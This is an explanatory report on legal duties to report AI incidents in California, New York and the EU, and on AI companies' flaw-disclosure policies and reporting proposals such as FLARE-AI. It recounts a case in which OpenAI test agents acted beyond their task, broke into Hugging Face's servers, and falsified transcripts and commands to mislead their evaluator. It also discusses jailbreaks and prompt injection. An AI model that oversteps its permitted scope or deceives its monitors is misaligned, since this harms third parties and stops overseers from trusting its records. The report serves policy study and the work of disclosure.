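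OpenAI took even longer to report unauthorized access on June 18 to a portal of Medicare, the US public health insurance program. It learned of the access sometime in August and told the government on September 10, 84 days after the event and 10 to 40 days after finding out. OpenAI had informed Hugging Face on the same day it connected itself to that company's breach, but Hugging Face had already announced the breach and was looking for the culprit.

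If the reporting deadline starts when the developer discovers an incident, a developer with poor monitoring can report on time and still leave a victim uninformed for months. The victim may not notice the incident either, and if it does, it may not be able to tell whose model was involved. Hugging Face could identify OpenAI only after the two companies compared the credentials and accounts in their records.

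### California's "critical safety incident"

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on January 1, 2026. It applies to developers of frontier models, which it defines as models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. In the California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025), a critical safety incident is any of the following:

- unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or changing or removing them, that results in death or bodily injury;
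- harm from a catastrophic risk that has become real;
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a frontier model that "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer to subvert the controls or monitoring" of that developer. This has to happen outside an evaluation designed to produce the behavior, and in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

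A catastrophic risk is a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also contribute in one of several listed ways, such as carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or evading its developer's control.

A developer has to report to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days of discovering the incident. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The act places the 15-day duty on all frontier developers, although Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), a law firm, describes it as one for "large" frontier developers, meaning those with annual revenue above $500 million. OpenAI is covered either way. Large developers that break the rules face penalties of up to $1 million per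 violation, which the state attorney general enforces, according to O'Melveny, another law firm.

The report needs only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a plain description, and a statement of whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of a model. The California Legislature exempted these reports from the state's public records law, though officials may share them with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies. From 2027, Cal OES must publish an annual summary with anonymous, combined information. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* pointed out that reporting an incident to the state is therefore different from disclosing it to the public.

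Members of the public can also report critical safety incidents to Cal OES, according to Sidley's summary of the bill. This is one of the few official routes open to outside researchers, but it uses the same narrow definition. If a researcher knew that an agent had broken into a company's servers, the break-in might not qualify unless someone was hurt or the model had deceived its developer.

Large developers must also send Cal OES summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. They normally do this every three months, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. The state could learn about a dangerous prototype from these summaries even if no event qualified as an incident, but they are confidential and depend on what the developer chose to assess.

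### Did the Hugging Face breach qualify in California?

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told a legislative hearing on August 10 that the breach "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. The agency later said that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". Attorney General Rob Bonta has announced an investigation of the breach.

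Snow's conclusion is clearly right for the three categories that require harm, since nobody died or was physically injured and the known costs are far below $1 billion. The deception category is less clear. In July, Arnold and Llerena (2026) went through its requirements in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI, and considered each one uncertain.

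One requirement is deception. Arnold and Llerena noted that public reports did not yet show whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. The August reports supplied that evidence about two weeks after Snow spoke. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had researched ways to alter or delete their own transcripts. The agents also developed a way to make it look as if they had run a different command. Roughly 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated contained successful fakes, all on a small scale.

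OpenAI confirms that the agents tried to trick their evaluator, but says that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately receive. Both findings could be true if OpenAI keeps a separate record that agents cannot alter. The law does not clearly require the deception to succeed, since it covers techniques used "to subvert" controls or monitoring. OpenAI could reply that the agents were targeting an exam grader, which is not a safety control. It found little evidence that they tried to mislead human reviewers.

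KQED reads the exception for evaluations as exempting the kind of safety test OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena's narrower reading fits the wording better, because the exception covers only an evaluation designed to elicit "this behavior". OpenAI designed ExploitGym runs to measure whether models could exploit the software it assigned them, not whether they would falsify records or attack another company. If every test were exempt, developers would have no duty to report a model's deception during testing, when they watch it most closely.

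The requirement of increased catastrophic risk is the hardest to meet. Arnold and Llerena considered the breach too far removed from mass casualties or enormous property damage to qualify. OpenAI could also argue that its products have safeguards the test agents lacked. In one OpenAI experiment, its products' instructions and software reduced the models' tendency to attack outside infrastructure more than 100-fold.

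However, the act's definition of catastrophic risk refers specifically to models that carry out unsupervised cyberattacks or evade their developer's control, and the agents did both. OpenAI described their abilities as a "critical shift in the security landscape" and called similar attacks by criminals or hostile states a credible near-term threat. A state official could reasonably conclude that the breach showed a higher risk of a billion-dollar attack, even though it caused much less damage.

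The case for calling the breach a critical safety incident was therefore stronger by the end of August than at the hearing, though it remains arguable. If the breach did qualify, and OpenAI discovered it on July 20, the report was due on August 4. OpenAI had publicly announced the breach by then, but that is not the same as reporting it to Cal OES. According to KQED, a spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had been in contact with law enforcement and other authorities, but apparently did not name them.

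California legislators had considered wider definitions. Late amendments to SB 53 limited certain categories to incidents that actually result in harm, according to the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025). If loss of control had counted without an injury, OpenAI would have struggled to argue that the breach fell outside the law. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that he thought his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the breach. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024.

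### New York's 72-hour deadline

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, so it did not apply to the Hugging Face breach. The version the legislature passed in 2025 defined a "safety incident" to include cases in which a frontier model acted on its own, without a user's request, if this gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The breach would have fitted that description quite well, because the agents acted without instructions and the definition did not require proof of deception.

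New York later amended its act to bring it closer to California's. According to Arnold and Llerena, New York, California and Illinois now define a "critical safety incident" identically. The argument about the breach would therefore be the same in New York as in California. Writers who cite New York's older definition are describing a rule that will not take effect.

The main difference is New York's shorter deadline. Developers will have 72 hours after determining that an incident has occurred to report it to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. For a discovery like OpenAI's on July 20, the report would be due on July 23. A short deadline encourages developers to notify the state while an attack may still be in progress. It could also encourage them to take longer to decide whether an event meets the definition, particularly when the definition depends on a model's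 deception and the probability of a catastrophe. New York took much of its text from California, so it will probably accept reports from the public and keep developers' reports confidential much as California does.

### The EU's "serious incident"

The EU AI Act uses a different definition. Under Article 3(49), a serious incident is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to any of these:

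- a person's death or serious harm to their health;
- a "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure;
- an infringement of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

Providers of the most capable general-purpose models, those with "systemic risk", must report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay, and to national authorities where appropriate. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) sets specific deadlines for these reports. The code is voluntary, but OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft have signed it.

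| Type of incident under the code | First report due after the developer learns its model was involved |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and theft of model weights | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days |

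Signatories then update the AI Office at least every four weeks until they have resolved the incident, and send a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The developer would have to keep investigating and reporting, whereas California requires one brief statement. The act does not require the AI Office to publish these reports. Arnold and Llerena note that Article 78(5) lets European authorities share confidential information with other countries under suitable agreements, so US officials might learn of an American company's incident from Europe.

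Anyone can complain to a national market surveillance authority about a violation of the EU AI Act, and companies that build on a general-purpose model can complain to the AI Office about its provider. Neither route is specifically for incidents, so the EU has no close equivalent to California's public reporting mechanism.

This paragraph interprets the European texts and does not report a decision by the AI Office. The code offers the most direct reason to report the Hugging Face breach, because it names cyberattacks and sets a five-day deadline for serious breaches. OpenAI learned of its models' involvement on July 20, so the first report would have been due on July 25. But the code sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents and cannot by itself add a category of serious incident to the act, so a cautious lawyer would still check whether the breach caused one of the four harms listed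 in the act.

Hugging Face is unlikely to count as critical infrastructure, and it recovered, so the disruption was not irreversible. The break-in may count as harm to property if that includes the cost of rebuilding servers and replacing credentials, though the companies have not published a figure. The agents also read records connected with users' search queries. If these identified people in the EU, the access might have led to an infringement of data protection, which is a fundamental right there, but Hugging Face described the records only as operational metadata.

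It is also unclear how far the duty applies to a model that a developer uses only internally. The research prototype, which did most of the damage, was never for sale. But OpenAI could not rely entirely on the argument that the model was internal, because agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol also ran commands on a Hugging Face server and copied private data.

### When a report should be due

The disputed points in all three jurisdictions concern facts that a developer may not know for weeks. OpenAI took more than a month to publish its full account of the agents' actions, and outside investigators found the evidence of falsified transcripts in records that only OpenAI held. Arnold and Llerena criticize the state laws for making a developer judge how serious an event was to determine whether a report is due, when the report should give officials the information they need to make that judgment.

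One proposal is that developers should report events likely to change what a government knows about AI risks. These would include unexpected behavior, advanced abilities in dangerous fields and security failures, and developers would not need to show that anyone was injured. The Hugging Face breach would qualify on all three grounds.

Under a broader reporting duty, Cal OES would receive many more reports, some of them about trivial faults, and with few AI specialists it might overlook the important ones. Developers might also test their models less thoroughly if each problem they found created legal work. Arnold and Llerena recognize this danger and propose minimum testing standards, so that a company cannot avoid reporting by not looking for problems. They would also let developers combine and anonymize some reports.

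One proposal for incidents that need a quick response is for the developer to send a simple notice first and a fuller report once it has the problem under control. OpenAI could have sent such a notice on July 20, when it knew that its agents had probably broken into another company but not how many had taken part or whether they had tried to hide the break-in.

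## A survey of 264 AI companies' disclosure policies

OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic have unusually detailed rules on reporting AI flaws. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined the public policies of 264 AI companies and found that 36% had no channel for reporting flaws of any kind and only 18% mentioned AI risks.

The three University of Edinburgh researchers collected policies up to August 2025. Piao and colleagues report the same main figures in the version for the 2026 USENIX Security conference, so a citation dated 2026 still refers to the rules of mid-2025, before Google opened its AI reward program and OpenAI launched its safety bounty.

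### How the researchers sampled companies and coded policies

Piao and colleagues identified AI companies from Gartner's product lists rather than from the companies' own descriptions, because many companies exaggerate their use of AI in marketing. Gartner is a market research company whose customers consult the lists when deciding what to buy. The researchers used lists in nine AI categories, including model providers, generative AI apps, coding assistants and data science platforms. They counted each company once, under its most significant product, so a company with both a foundation model and a coding assistant counts as a model provider.

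This method covers the large suppliers, including DeepSeek, Huawei and Apple, but misses many small companies that add someone else's model to an ordinary product. A preliminary look suggested that these small companies had not yet written rules about AI flaws, so the 18% figure is probably too high for the whole industry.

The researchers searched for policies on three bounty platforms, on the web, and in security.txt files, where websites list their security contacts. They then checked each company's own site. They found 168 policies, and no reporting channel for the other 96 companies. They may have missed a few, but anyone trying to report a flaw would probably have trouble finding those too.

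The researchers first divided the 168 policies into 15 standard elements, such as scope, rewards and safe harbor. They then extracted the passages about AI from the 48 companies that mentioned it and split them into 422 units, each expressing one idea. Two of them independently coded a random sample of 100 units and compared the results using Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

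κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of units on which the coders agreed, and p_e is the share on which they would have agreed by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. The coders' kappa was 0.816. If they would have agreed on 10% of the units by chance, for example, this kappa means they actually agreed on about 83%. They discussed their disagreements, and the first author coded the remaining 322 units alone. A high kappa shows that the coders applied the categories consistently, but it doesn't measure whether the categories were well chosen.

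For comparison, the researchers used the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures that journalists, researchers and others submit. It held 1,130 incidents in December 2024, and the researchers linked 320 of them to companies that mentioned AI in their policies. They also took 260 papers on AI attacks from four security conferences between 2020 and 2024 and sorted them by topic.

### Reporting channels and the three profiles

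More companies offered a bounty than any other kind of channel.

| What the company offers | Share of the 264 companies |
|---|---|
| Bug bounty | 40% |
| Disclosure policy without payment | 16% |
| Contact address or similar channel only | 8% |
| No public channel | 36% |

Only 8% of model providers had no reporting channel, compared with 68% of companies with data science and machine learning platforms. Piao and colleagues suggest that outsiders may find these platforms harder to reach than a public chatbot, so the gap may be less dangerous than it looks.

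Policies that mentioned AI were also fuller in general. Of these, 67% offered some form of safe harbor, compared with 18% of policies that did not mention AI, and 65% made commitments about response times, compared with 31%. Mentioning AI probably did not cause the difference, since a company with an experienced security team is more likely both to write a thorough policy and to think about AI. Many policies evidently contain no promise of safe harbor, which conflicts with the researchers' remark that disclosure policies at least protect people from legal action.

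The researchers sorted all 264 companies into three profiles, which they called proactive, silent and restrictive.

| Profile | How the company treats AI reports | Companies | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Proactive (46)** | Encourages them and gives detailed rules | 9 | Google, Microsoft, Meta, Anthropic |
| | Adds AI products or flaws to its existing policy | 29 | Amazon, Apple, Nvidia |
| | Sends them to a separate, unpaid channel | 8 | OpenAI, GitHub, Dropbox |
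| **Silent (115)** | Runs its own policy, which does not mention AI | 66 | Cursor |
| | Uses a bounty platform but has not added AI to its policy | 49 | |
| **Restrictive (103)** | Has no reporting channel | 96 | |
| | Refuses AI reports | 7 | Tripadvisor, Skroutz, Nubank |

The "restrictive" label can be misleading because it covers 39% of the companies, but only seven of them, about 3% of the sample, had decided to turn AI reports away. One of the seven, Nubank, described its exclusion as temporary. The other 96 companies with this label had no channel for reporting ordinary security flaws either, so the lack of one for AI is not evidence of their view of AI.

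### Which AI flaws companies accept

The researchers found 140 statements that a particular kind of AI flaw was in or out of scope. The table shows the kinds most relevant to the disputes over definitions.

| Kind of flaw | In scope | Out of scope | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data access | 9 | 0 | 100% |
| Authorization | 8 | 0 | 100% |
| Model extraction (copying a model through its answers) | 9 | 1 | 90% |
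| Information disclosure | 7 | 2 | 78% |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 | 45% |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 | 27% |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 | 14% |

These percentages come from very small numbers. If one more of the seven companies that mentioned hallucinations had accepted them, the acceptance rate would have doubled to 29%. One more acceptance would have raised the rate for jailbreaks from 27% to 36%. The difference in rates between data access and jailbreaking is large enough to take seriously, but the one between jailbreaking and hallucination is not.

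The denominators also leave out most companies. Only 11 of the 264 stated a position on jailbreaks. Companies may be more likely to name a flaw when they want to exclude it, because a general policy already covers much of what they accept. If so, the acceptance rates for jailbreaks and hallucinations understate how often companies would accept reports of them in practice. But an "in scope" entry can hide strict conditions. For example, a bounty that accepts only universal jailbreaks would presumably count as accepting jailbreaks.

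A company's response to a problem could depend heavily on how the company describes it. The email assistant's leak of private mail would count as data access, which all nine companies that mentioned it accepted, but also as prompt injection, which four of 14 excluded. The wrong dose could count as a hallucination (14% acceptance rate) or as harmful output (45%).

The category "harmful or insecure output" seems to cover both harmful content and software faults. Some companies use "insecure output handling" to mean a fault in which a program uses a model's answer without checking it, such as by running code in the answer. A company could accept reports of that fault but reject a complaint about offensive text, so the ten acceptances in this category do not show that ten companies wanted reports about harmful content.

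Some of Piao and colleagues' figures conflict, though not enough to change the broad pattern. They give the acceptance rate for harmful output as both 42% and 45%, and for hallucinations as both 14% and 17%. Their counts support 45% and 14%. They put the number of linked incidents at 319 in one place and 320 in others. In a larger discrepancy, they report that 48 companies (18%) mentioned AI, but their profiles include 46 proactive companies and seven that refused AI reports, which makes 53 (20%).

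### Reasons for exclusion, and what AI flaws earn

Companies gave several reasons for leaving AI flaws out of scope:

- **Too little demonstrable impact** (eight companies). Asana excluded bugs with "no measurable security impact".
- **Expected behavior** (seven). Skyscanner described some problems as acceptable behavior from a language model.
- **Poor reproducibility** (five). Meta excluded problems that a researcher could not consistently reproduce.
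- **Low risk** (four). GitHub accepted the risk as a trade-off between security and usability.
- **No possible patch** (two, including OpenAI).

Few companies excluded a problem because models are hard to fix, although this difficulty is central to OpenAI's argument and Google made a similar point about jailbreaks. Far more excluded a problem because they saw no serious harm or regarded the behavior as normal. Better methods of repairing models would therefore not bring most of these problems into scope unless companies also accepted that harmful content can be a serious impact.

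Unlike the other reasons for excluding an attack, reproducibility concerns the evidence in a report rather than the kind of flaw. A company that excludes an attack on these grounds could accept it if the researcher supplied results from many trials.

Only 33 bounty programs published rewards for the AI flaws they accepted. Of these, 20 used the same price list for AI and conventional flaws. Nine paid more for AI flaws than for most conventional ones of similar severity, and four paid less. No company offered more for an AI flaw than for its most serious conventional flaw.

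The nine companies with higher price lists for AI flaws may pay more because the product is important, not because they consider the flaws worse. Many of them classed their AI products as core assets. The comparison also leaves out problems that companies refuse to pay for. For example, a researcher may earn more for a data access flaw because it is in an AI product, but nothing for a jailbreak in the same product.

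### How companies' policies changed

Piao and colleagues used archived web pages and platforms' change logs to trace 205 AI-related policy changes by 46 companies. They date the earliest to December 2018, when Tripadvisor excluded its AI product from its bug bounty. Seven companies made changes in 2023, at least 20 in 2024, and more than 15 in 2025 by August.

Academics had studied many of these problems for years before companies accepted reports of them. Researchers published the first model extraction attack in 2016, but no company in the sample explicitly accepted reports of such attacks until Google and Microsoft did in 2023. The delay was much shorter for jailbreaks and prompt injection, which people discussed widely only after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022.

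The survey's date for when Asana began accepting prompt injection reports looks doubtful. It is given as March 2020 in one place and June 2020 in another. Both are more than two years before the attack became widely known, so the date may reflect an error in the archived record or its interpretation. If it is excluded, companies appear to have responded to prompt injection after the public discussion, not before it.

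A late policy change also doesn't prove that a company ignored earlier reports. It may have accepted them under general rules about stolen data, or dealt with the problem through its own testing.

### The mismatch between incidents and accepted reports

Piao and colleagues class 41% of the incidents linked to the companies as content safety issues, with 26% involving discrimination or toxic content and 15% involving misinformation. Only 5% of the 264 companies, or about 13, accepted reports of these issues. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft gave considerable space in their policies to model theft and adversarial examples, though these together accounted for less than 10% of incidents.

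The researchers elsewhere put toxic and false content at 47% of incidents, which is hard to reconcile with their other figures. Toxic content is only part of the 26%, and false or misleading information makes up 94% of the 15%, so together they should not exceed about 40%. The 41% figure is safer to cite.

The 41% is a share of events and the 5% is a share of companies, so there is no reason to expect them to match. If every company accepted content reports, the second figure would be 100% and the first would still be 41%. The 5% is 13 of all 264 companies, including the 96 with no channel for reporting any kind of flaw. Those 13 are about 8% of the companies with a channel and, if all 13 mentioned AI, 27% of the 48 that did.

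A better measure would be the share of content incidents involving a company willing to accept reports about such incidents. The researchers did not calculate this, but they published their dataset, so others could. The share might well be low, because incidents are concentrated in a few companies. OpenAI accounted for 26% of the company references in misinformation incidents, and the OpenAI policy the researchers studied put such problems out of scope. The survey counts OpenAI as one company in 264, although its rule mattered more to the public than those of dozens of small suppliers.

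Content incidents make up 41% of those recorded, but this could be far from their true share because the data come largely from press coverage and public submissions. A chatbot's false claim about a politician is easy to notice and makes a good story, while a company may quietly fix a data leak that nobody reports. To illustrate with invented rates, suppose 10% of content incidents reach the database but only 2% of other incidents do. The 41 content incidents in every 100 recorded would then represent 410 real ones, and the other 59 would represent 2,950, so content would make up only 12% of all incidents.

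Successful bounties could also distort the comparison, because fewer data leaks become incidents if companies pay researchers to find them and then fix them early. The small number of recorded model thefts may mean that companies worry too much about theft, that their precautions work, or that they have not noticed the thefts.

A company whose disclosure policy doesn't mention AI may still accept reports about it. Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, had such a policy but fixed a flaw that let an attacker use prompt injection to run code. HackerOne and Bugcrowd also let people select AI flaws on their submission forms, even when a company using the platform hasn't updated its policy.

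HackerOne reported that 1,121 of its customers' programs had AI in scope in 2025, up 270% in a year. HackerOne's *How AI Security Is Transforming Offensive Security* defines this count more loosely, also including programs that had received a valid AI report. HackerOne sells these programs and benefits from showing demand for them, and many of its customers are outside the AI industry. Even so, the figure suggests that far more programs deal with AI flaws than a search of published policies would find. It does not measure how many accept complaints about content.

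**Private programs.** Ten companies in the sample ran bounties whose scope only invited researchers could see. Piao and colleagues also could not observe internal testing or contracts with outside specialists. Some companies may therefore pay for work on harmful content, which would improve their products, without giving the public a way to report problems such as a wrong dose.

These objections weaken the claim that companies neglect the most common harms, but they have much less effect on the narrower finding that few companies tell the public where to report harmful content. Barton-Cooper and Gleave similarly write that many companies offer no official way to report jailbreaks, and Longpre and colleagues note that many programs exclude bias, unfairness and misinformation.

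The researchers recommend that companies at least track content issues through dedicated safety channels and usage monitoring, and share enough data for outsiders to study the harm. They consider OpenAI's reports on malicious use a step in this direction. They do not argue that content issues belong in vulnerability programs, and the mismatch does not prove that companies should pay for reports of these issues.

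### Whether AI flaws need new policies

Piao and colleagues offer two interpretations of their results and don't choose between them. One, the outcome-based view, is that existing policies already cover AI flaws. The acceptance rates give this some support. Companies accepted 29 of the 32 AI flaws (91%) they described by the protection broken, such as control over data access, compared with 25 of the 50 (50%) they described by features such as a model's answers.

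This evidence is partly circular, since companies set up security programs to receive reports of broken security. The researchers also note that 82% of companies have no AI-specific policy, and suggest that most see no need for one. But that figure includes companies with no policy at all. Among the 168 with a policy or contact channel, 120 (71%) did not mention AI, and some of those may not have considered the question.

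On the other reading, AI flaws need new rules. Companies that send AI reports to a separate address evidently think different staff should handle them. The researchers suggest, as a deliberate simplification, that software engineers receive ordinary bug reports and data scientists receive AI ones. They then ask how a data scientist is supposed to "patch" a model. They also note that Google and Microsoft, which handle very large numbers of vulnerabilities, have written detailed AI rules.

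Those two companies' experience is better evidence than the majority's silence, because they have handled enough AI reports to learn where ordinary rules fail. But both build their own models. A company that adds another developer's model to its product usually cannot retrain it, so by publishing a detailed policy on jailbreaks, the company might promise repairs it cannot make. The researchers recommend that such companies either forward reports to the model's developer or tell people which model they use and where to report its flaws. For many companies in the sample, either option would be more useful than copying Google's rules.

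The researchers are skeptical of companies that cite the difficulty of repair. In their view, a company that says a flaw can never be fixed directly is admitting that it sells a product with a permanent weakness. They compare this with the software industry's old habit, which the security engineer Ross Anderson summarized as "ship it Tuesday and get it right by version three". They expect customers to end up buying separate filters for protection, as they already buy security products for ordinary software.

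### Later changes and newer surveys

Several of the largest companies have changed their rules since August 2025, including OpenAI, with its *Safety Bug Bounty*, and Google, with its dedicated AI program. Each company is only 0.4% of the sample, so these changes hardly move the survey's percentages, but they affect products that hundreds of millions of people use.

Newer surveys cover fewer companies and different questions. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found a bounty or disclosure program for 18 of 30 AI agents (60%) at the end of 2025, close to the 64% of companies with a reporting channel in the Edinburgh study. The figure is low given that the index covers only agents that attract wide public interest or come from valuable or prominent companies. These programs also may not accept reports of AI flaws.

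*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on seven criteria for monitoring after a model's release, including whether the developer had a public bounty that covered the model, a process for reporting flaws, and a published policy on legal action against good-faith researchers. The average score was 43%. IBM met all seven criteria, while Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI met none. Microsoft declined to take part. The team collected its data between May and September 2025, so the results are only slightly newer than the Edinburgh ones.

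The index also measures how much a company discloses rather than how much it accepts. Piao and colleagues counted Anthropic among the nine companies most supportive of AI reports and put OpenAI in the group with unpaid channels. Wan and colleagues ranked OpenAI above Anthropic on bounties, because OpenAI described its AI bounty extensively. They gave Anthropic no credit because it had not published key terms of its own bounty.

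## Proposals for one reporting channel covering every kind of flaw

Under most companies' rules, outsiders have to classify a problem before they can report it. Someone who notices that an AI system gave the wrong dose of a drug must work out whether the developer would call it a hallucination, harmful content or something else, and then find the right address for reporting it. Some researchers propose that outsiders report any problem with an AI system through one channel, and that the organizations receiving the reports sort them.

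### What counts as a flaw

Longpre and colleagues use "flaw" for everything a single reporting channel would accept. They define it as a set of conditions or behaviors that allow the violation of "an explicit or implicit policy" related to safety, security or other undesirable effects of using an AI system. CERT/CC's definition of a vulnerability is almost the same but refers only to a security policy. Their wider definition covers the fraudulent bank messages and the wrong dose as well as the leaked mail, whether or not anyone meant harm.

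It leaves open whose policy counts. The bank messages break an explicit policy if the developer's terms forbid fraud. The written terms may even favor the developer in the case of the wrong dose. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* notes that Anthropic's terms disclaim any warranty of accuracy or reliability. The wrong dose is then a flaw only under an implicit policy, such as the expectation that an assistant won't recommend twice the safe amount of a heart drug. Almost everyone would accept that policy, but people disagree much more about how much a chatbot should flatter its users or what it should refuse to discuss.

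Policies also differ between companies. If one developer forbids sexually explicit fiction and another allows it, a prompt that produces it exposes a flaw in the first developer's product but normal behavior in the second's. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that defining a reportable flaw involves "normative choices about acceptable AI behavior". In their system, the reporter first decides whether the behavior is a flaw, and each recipient then decides again. Under that system, Microsoft could have received John Russell's Copilot findings as flaws and still declined to fix them.

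### Earlier proposals

Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, proposed a way to settle disputes and defined a flaw more narrowly, as unexpected behavior outside the "defined intent and scope" of a model's design. Developers would describe that intent and scope in an extended version of the model card, a standard document on a model's uses and limits.

A written baseline would help both sides, but a developer could use it to avoid responsibility, for example by declaring that its assistant is not meant for medical questions. Cattell and colleagues therefore wanted the scope to expand when people commonly use a model in ways its developer did not foresee. An independent panel would decide disputed cases. Similarly, in the CVE system, the nonprofit MITRE handles disputes over vulnerabilities that other organizations have assessed.

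Cattell and colleagues also wanted statistical evidence, because everyone expects a model to make some mistakes. A report that a spam filter missed one email is of little use, and even thousands of missed emails may not lead to much change, but a report describing an easy way around the filter is valuable. Google used much the same distinction for its abuse rewards in 2018. Cattell and colleagues recognized, however, that some failures are unacceptable even once, and a dangerous dose could be one of them.

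Longpre and colleagues report that organizers tried this framework at DEF CON 32, a hacker conference. Participants received a model card and prepared reports with statistical evidence, and an independent panel mediated disputes. Longpre and colleagues consider the approach feasible on that basis, though Avijit Ghosh helped write both papers. A conference trial also can't establish whether competing companies would accept a panel's decisions about their products.

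*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) took up the idea. According to Piao and colleagues, it called for standardized reports, legal protection for researchers and a way to relay reports along the AI supply chain. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) describes how a coordination center could relay such reports. Recipients would subscribe to tags. For example, Meta might receive every report tagged with its model Llama 3.3, and a government agency might receive those tagged as affecting cybersecurity.

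Other researchers doubt that security disclosure can cover every kind of AI flaw. *Position* (2024), a paper on the gap between established vulnerability disclosure and AI security, argues that adapting existing processes is "doomed to fail" because AI systems are too different. It describes some of the problems as fixable now and others as unresolved, including who owns a vulnerability and how to treat intellectual property. Ownership is difficult to settle when a jailbreak works on five companies' models, since no single company can fix it for the others.

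### What existing forms ask for

Longpre and colleagues built a reporting system called FLARE-AI (Flaw Reporting for AI). They first compared 12 systems run or proposed by AI developers, security organizations and groups that track AI incidents.

| Feature | Result across the 12 systems |
|---|---|
| Allows anonymous reports | 3 |
| Has a route to public disclosure | 9 |
| Has a process for sharing reports or coordinating with others | 8 |
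| Total number of fields | 7 (OpenAI's Bugcrowd form) to 53 (MITRE's form for attacks on AI) |
| Fewest and most required fields | 4 (OpenAI's Bugcrowd form) and 18 to 20 (the US cybersecurity agency CISA) |

Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors, even when the competitors' models could have the same flaw. Of the organizations compared, only CERT/CC and Google ask whether the reporter has published the finding or soon will, although recipients of reports said they need to know this to set priorities. The researchers examined OpenAI's Bugcrowd form in September 2025, so the comparison does not cover the safety program OpenAI announced in March 2026.

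The researchers also consulted 49 experts from 32 organizations between June and August 2025. The group included 14 academics, nine people from AI developers, and staff from bounty platforms, incident databases and coordination bodies. Most of the organizations were North American or European. People who report flaws generally wanted a short form, while those who receive the reports wanted enough detail to act on.

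Some changes came directly from these conversations. The designers renamed a field from "policy violations" to "potential policy violations" because filling in the original seemed like admitting wrongdoing. They also separated harm to individuals from harm to society, since a chatbot that flatters people may do little damage to any one user but a lot across millions of users.

### How FLARE-AI works

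The team released FLARE-AI in July 2026, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave. Its code is open, so other organizations can adapt it. Someone reporting a flaw goes through up to eight steps, starting with three yes-or-no questions.

One question is whether the report involves child sexual abuse material. Possessing such material can be a crime even for someone who wants to report it, so a "yes" stops the normal process and directs the reporter to the appropriate authorities. The other two questions are whether the flaw has already caused harm and whether someone with bad intent could use it. The answers lead to one of four kinds of report, which appear to fit the email assistant examples like this:

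| | Little use to someone with bad intent | Useful to someone with bad intent |
|---|---|---|
| **No harm yet** | Hazard: the user spots the wrong dose before sending it | Vulnerability: a researcher leaks mail from a test account |
| **Harm has occurred** | Real-world incident: the relative takes the wrong dose | Security incident: a fraudster sends the bank messages |

Reporters therefore still do some classifying. A wrong answer should only send the report down a less suitable path, whereas misclassifying a flaw under a company's scope rules can lead to rejection. The questions are also open to interpretation. In the paper's sample report, a researcher extracts part of an OpenAI model during testing and answers "yes" to the question about harm. Another researcher might reasonably have answered "no" and produced a vulnerability report.

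A reporter's answers determine which questions come next. For example, someone reporting a mistake with no possible attacker does not have to describe an attacker's methods. Only six fields are required, but reporters can fill in up to 30. They can choose "unknown" if they can't identify the model. It is less clear whether they can stay anonymous, because the paper describes contact information as optional but lists a "reporter identifier" among the required fields.

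FLARE-AI then produces a machine-readable report, in which each piece of information has a standard label, so a program can identify the affected model and convert the report into the format that CERT/CC or an incident database uses. Reporters can download the file and send it themselves, in which case FLARE-AI's servers do not store it. They can also choose recipients from dozens of developers, security agencies and databases, and FLARE-AI will send the report through a direct software connection or to an official email address.

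### One jailbreak, three developers

A shared channel would be most useful for flaws that affect several companies. Suppose a researcher finds a universal jailbreak that gets models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to help with cyberattacks. Nobody is known to have used it. The researcher answers "no" to the questions about abuse material and existing harm and "yes" to the one about bad intent, which leads to a vulnerability report.

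The researcher next selects the three models and gives the version of each and how they accessed it, such as through a website or another company's product. FLARE-AI shows each developer's usage policy so the researcher can identify the rules the answers may have broken. The researcher then describes the method and likely harm, and attaches the prompts. They can also enter test results in an optional field, perhaps 45 successes in 50 attempts on one model, 30 on another and 10 on the third. Each company's engineers would then know roughly how many times to repeat the test.

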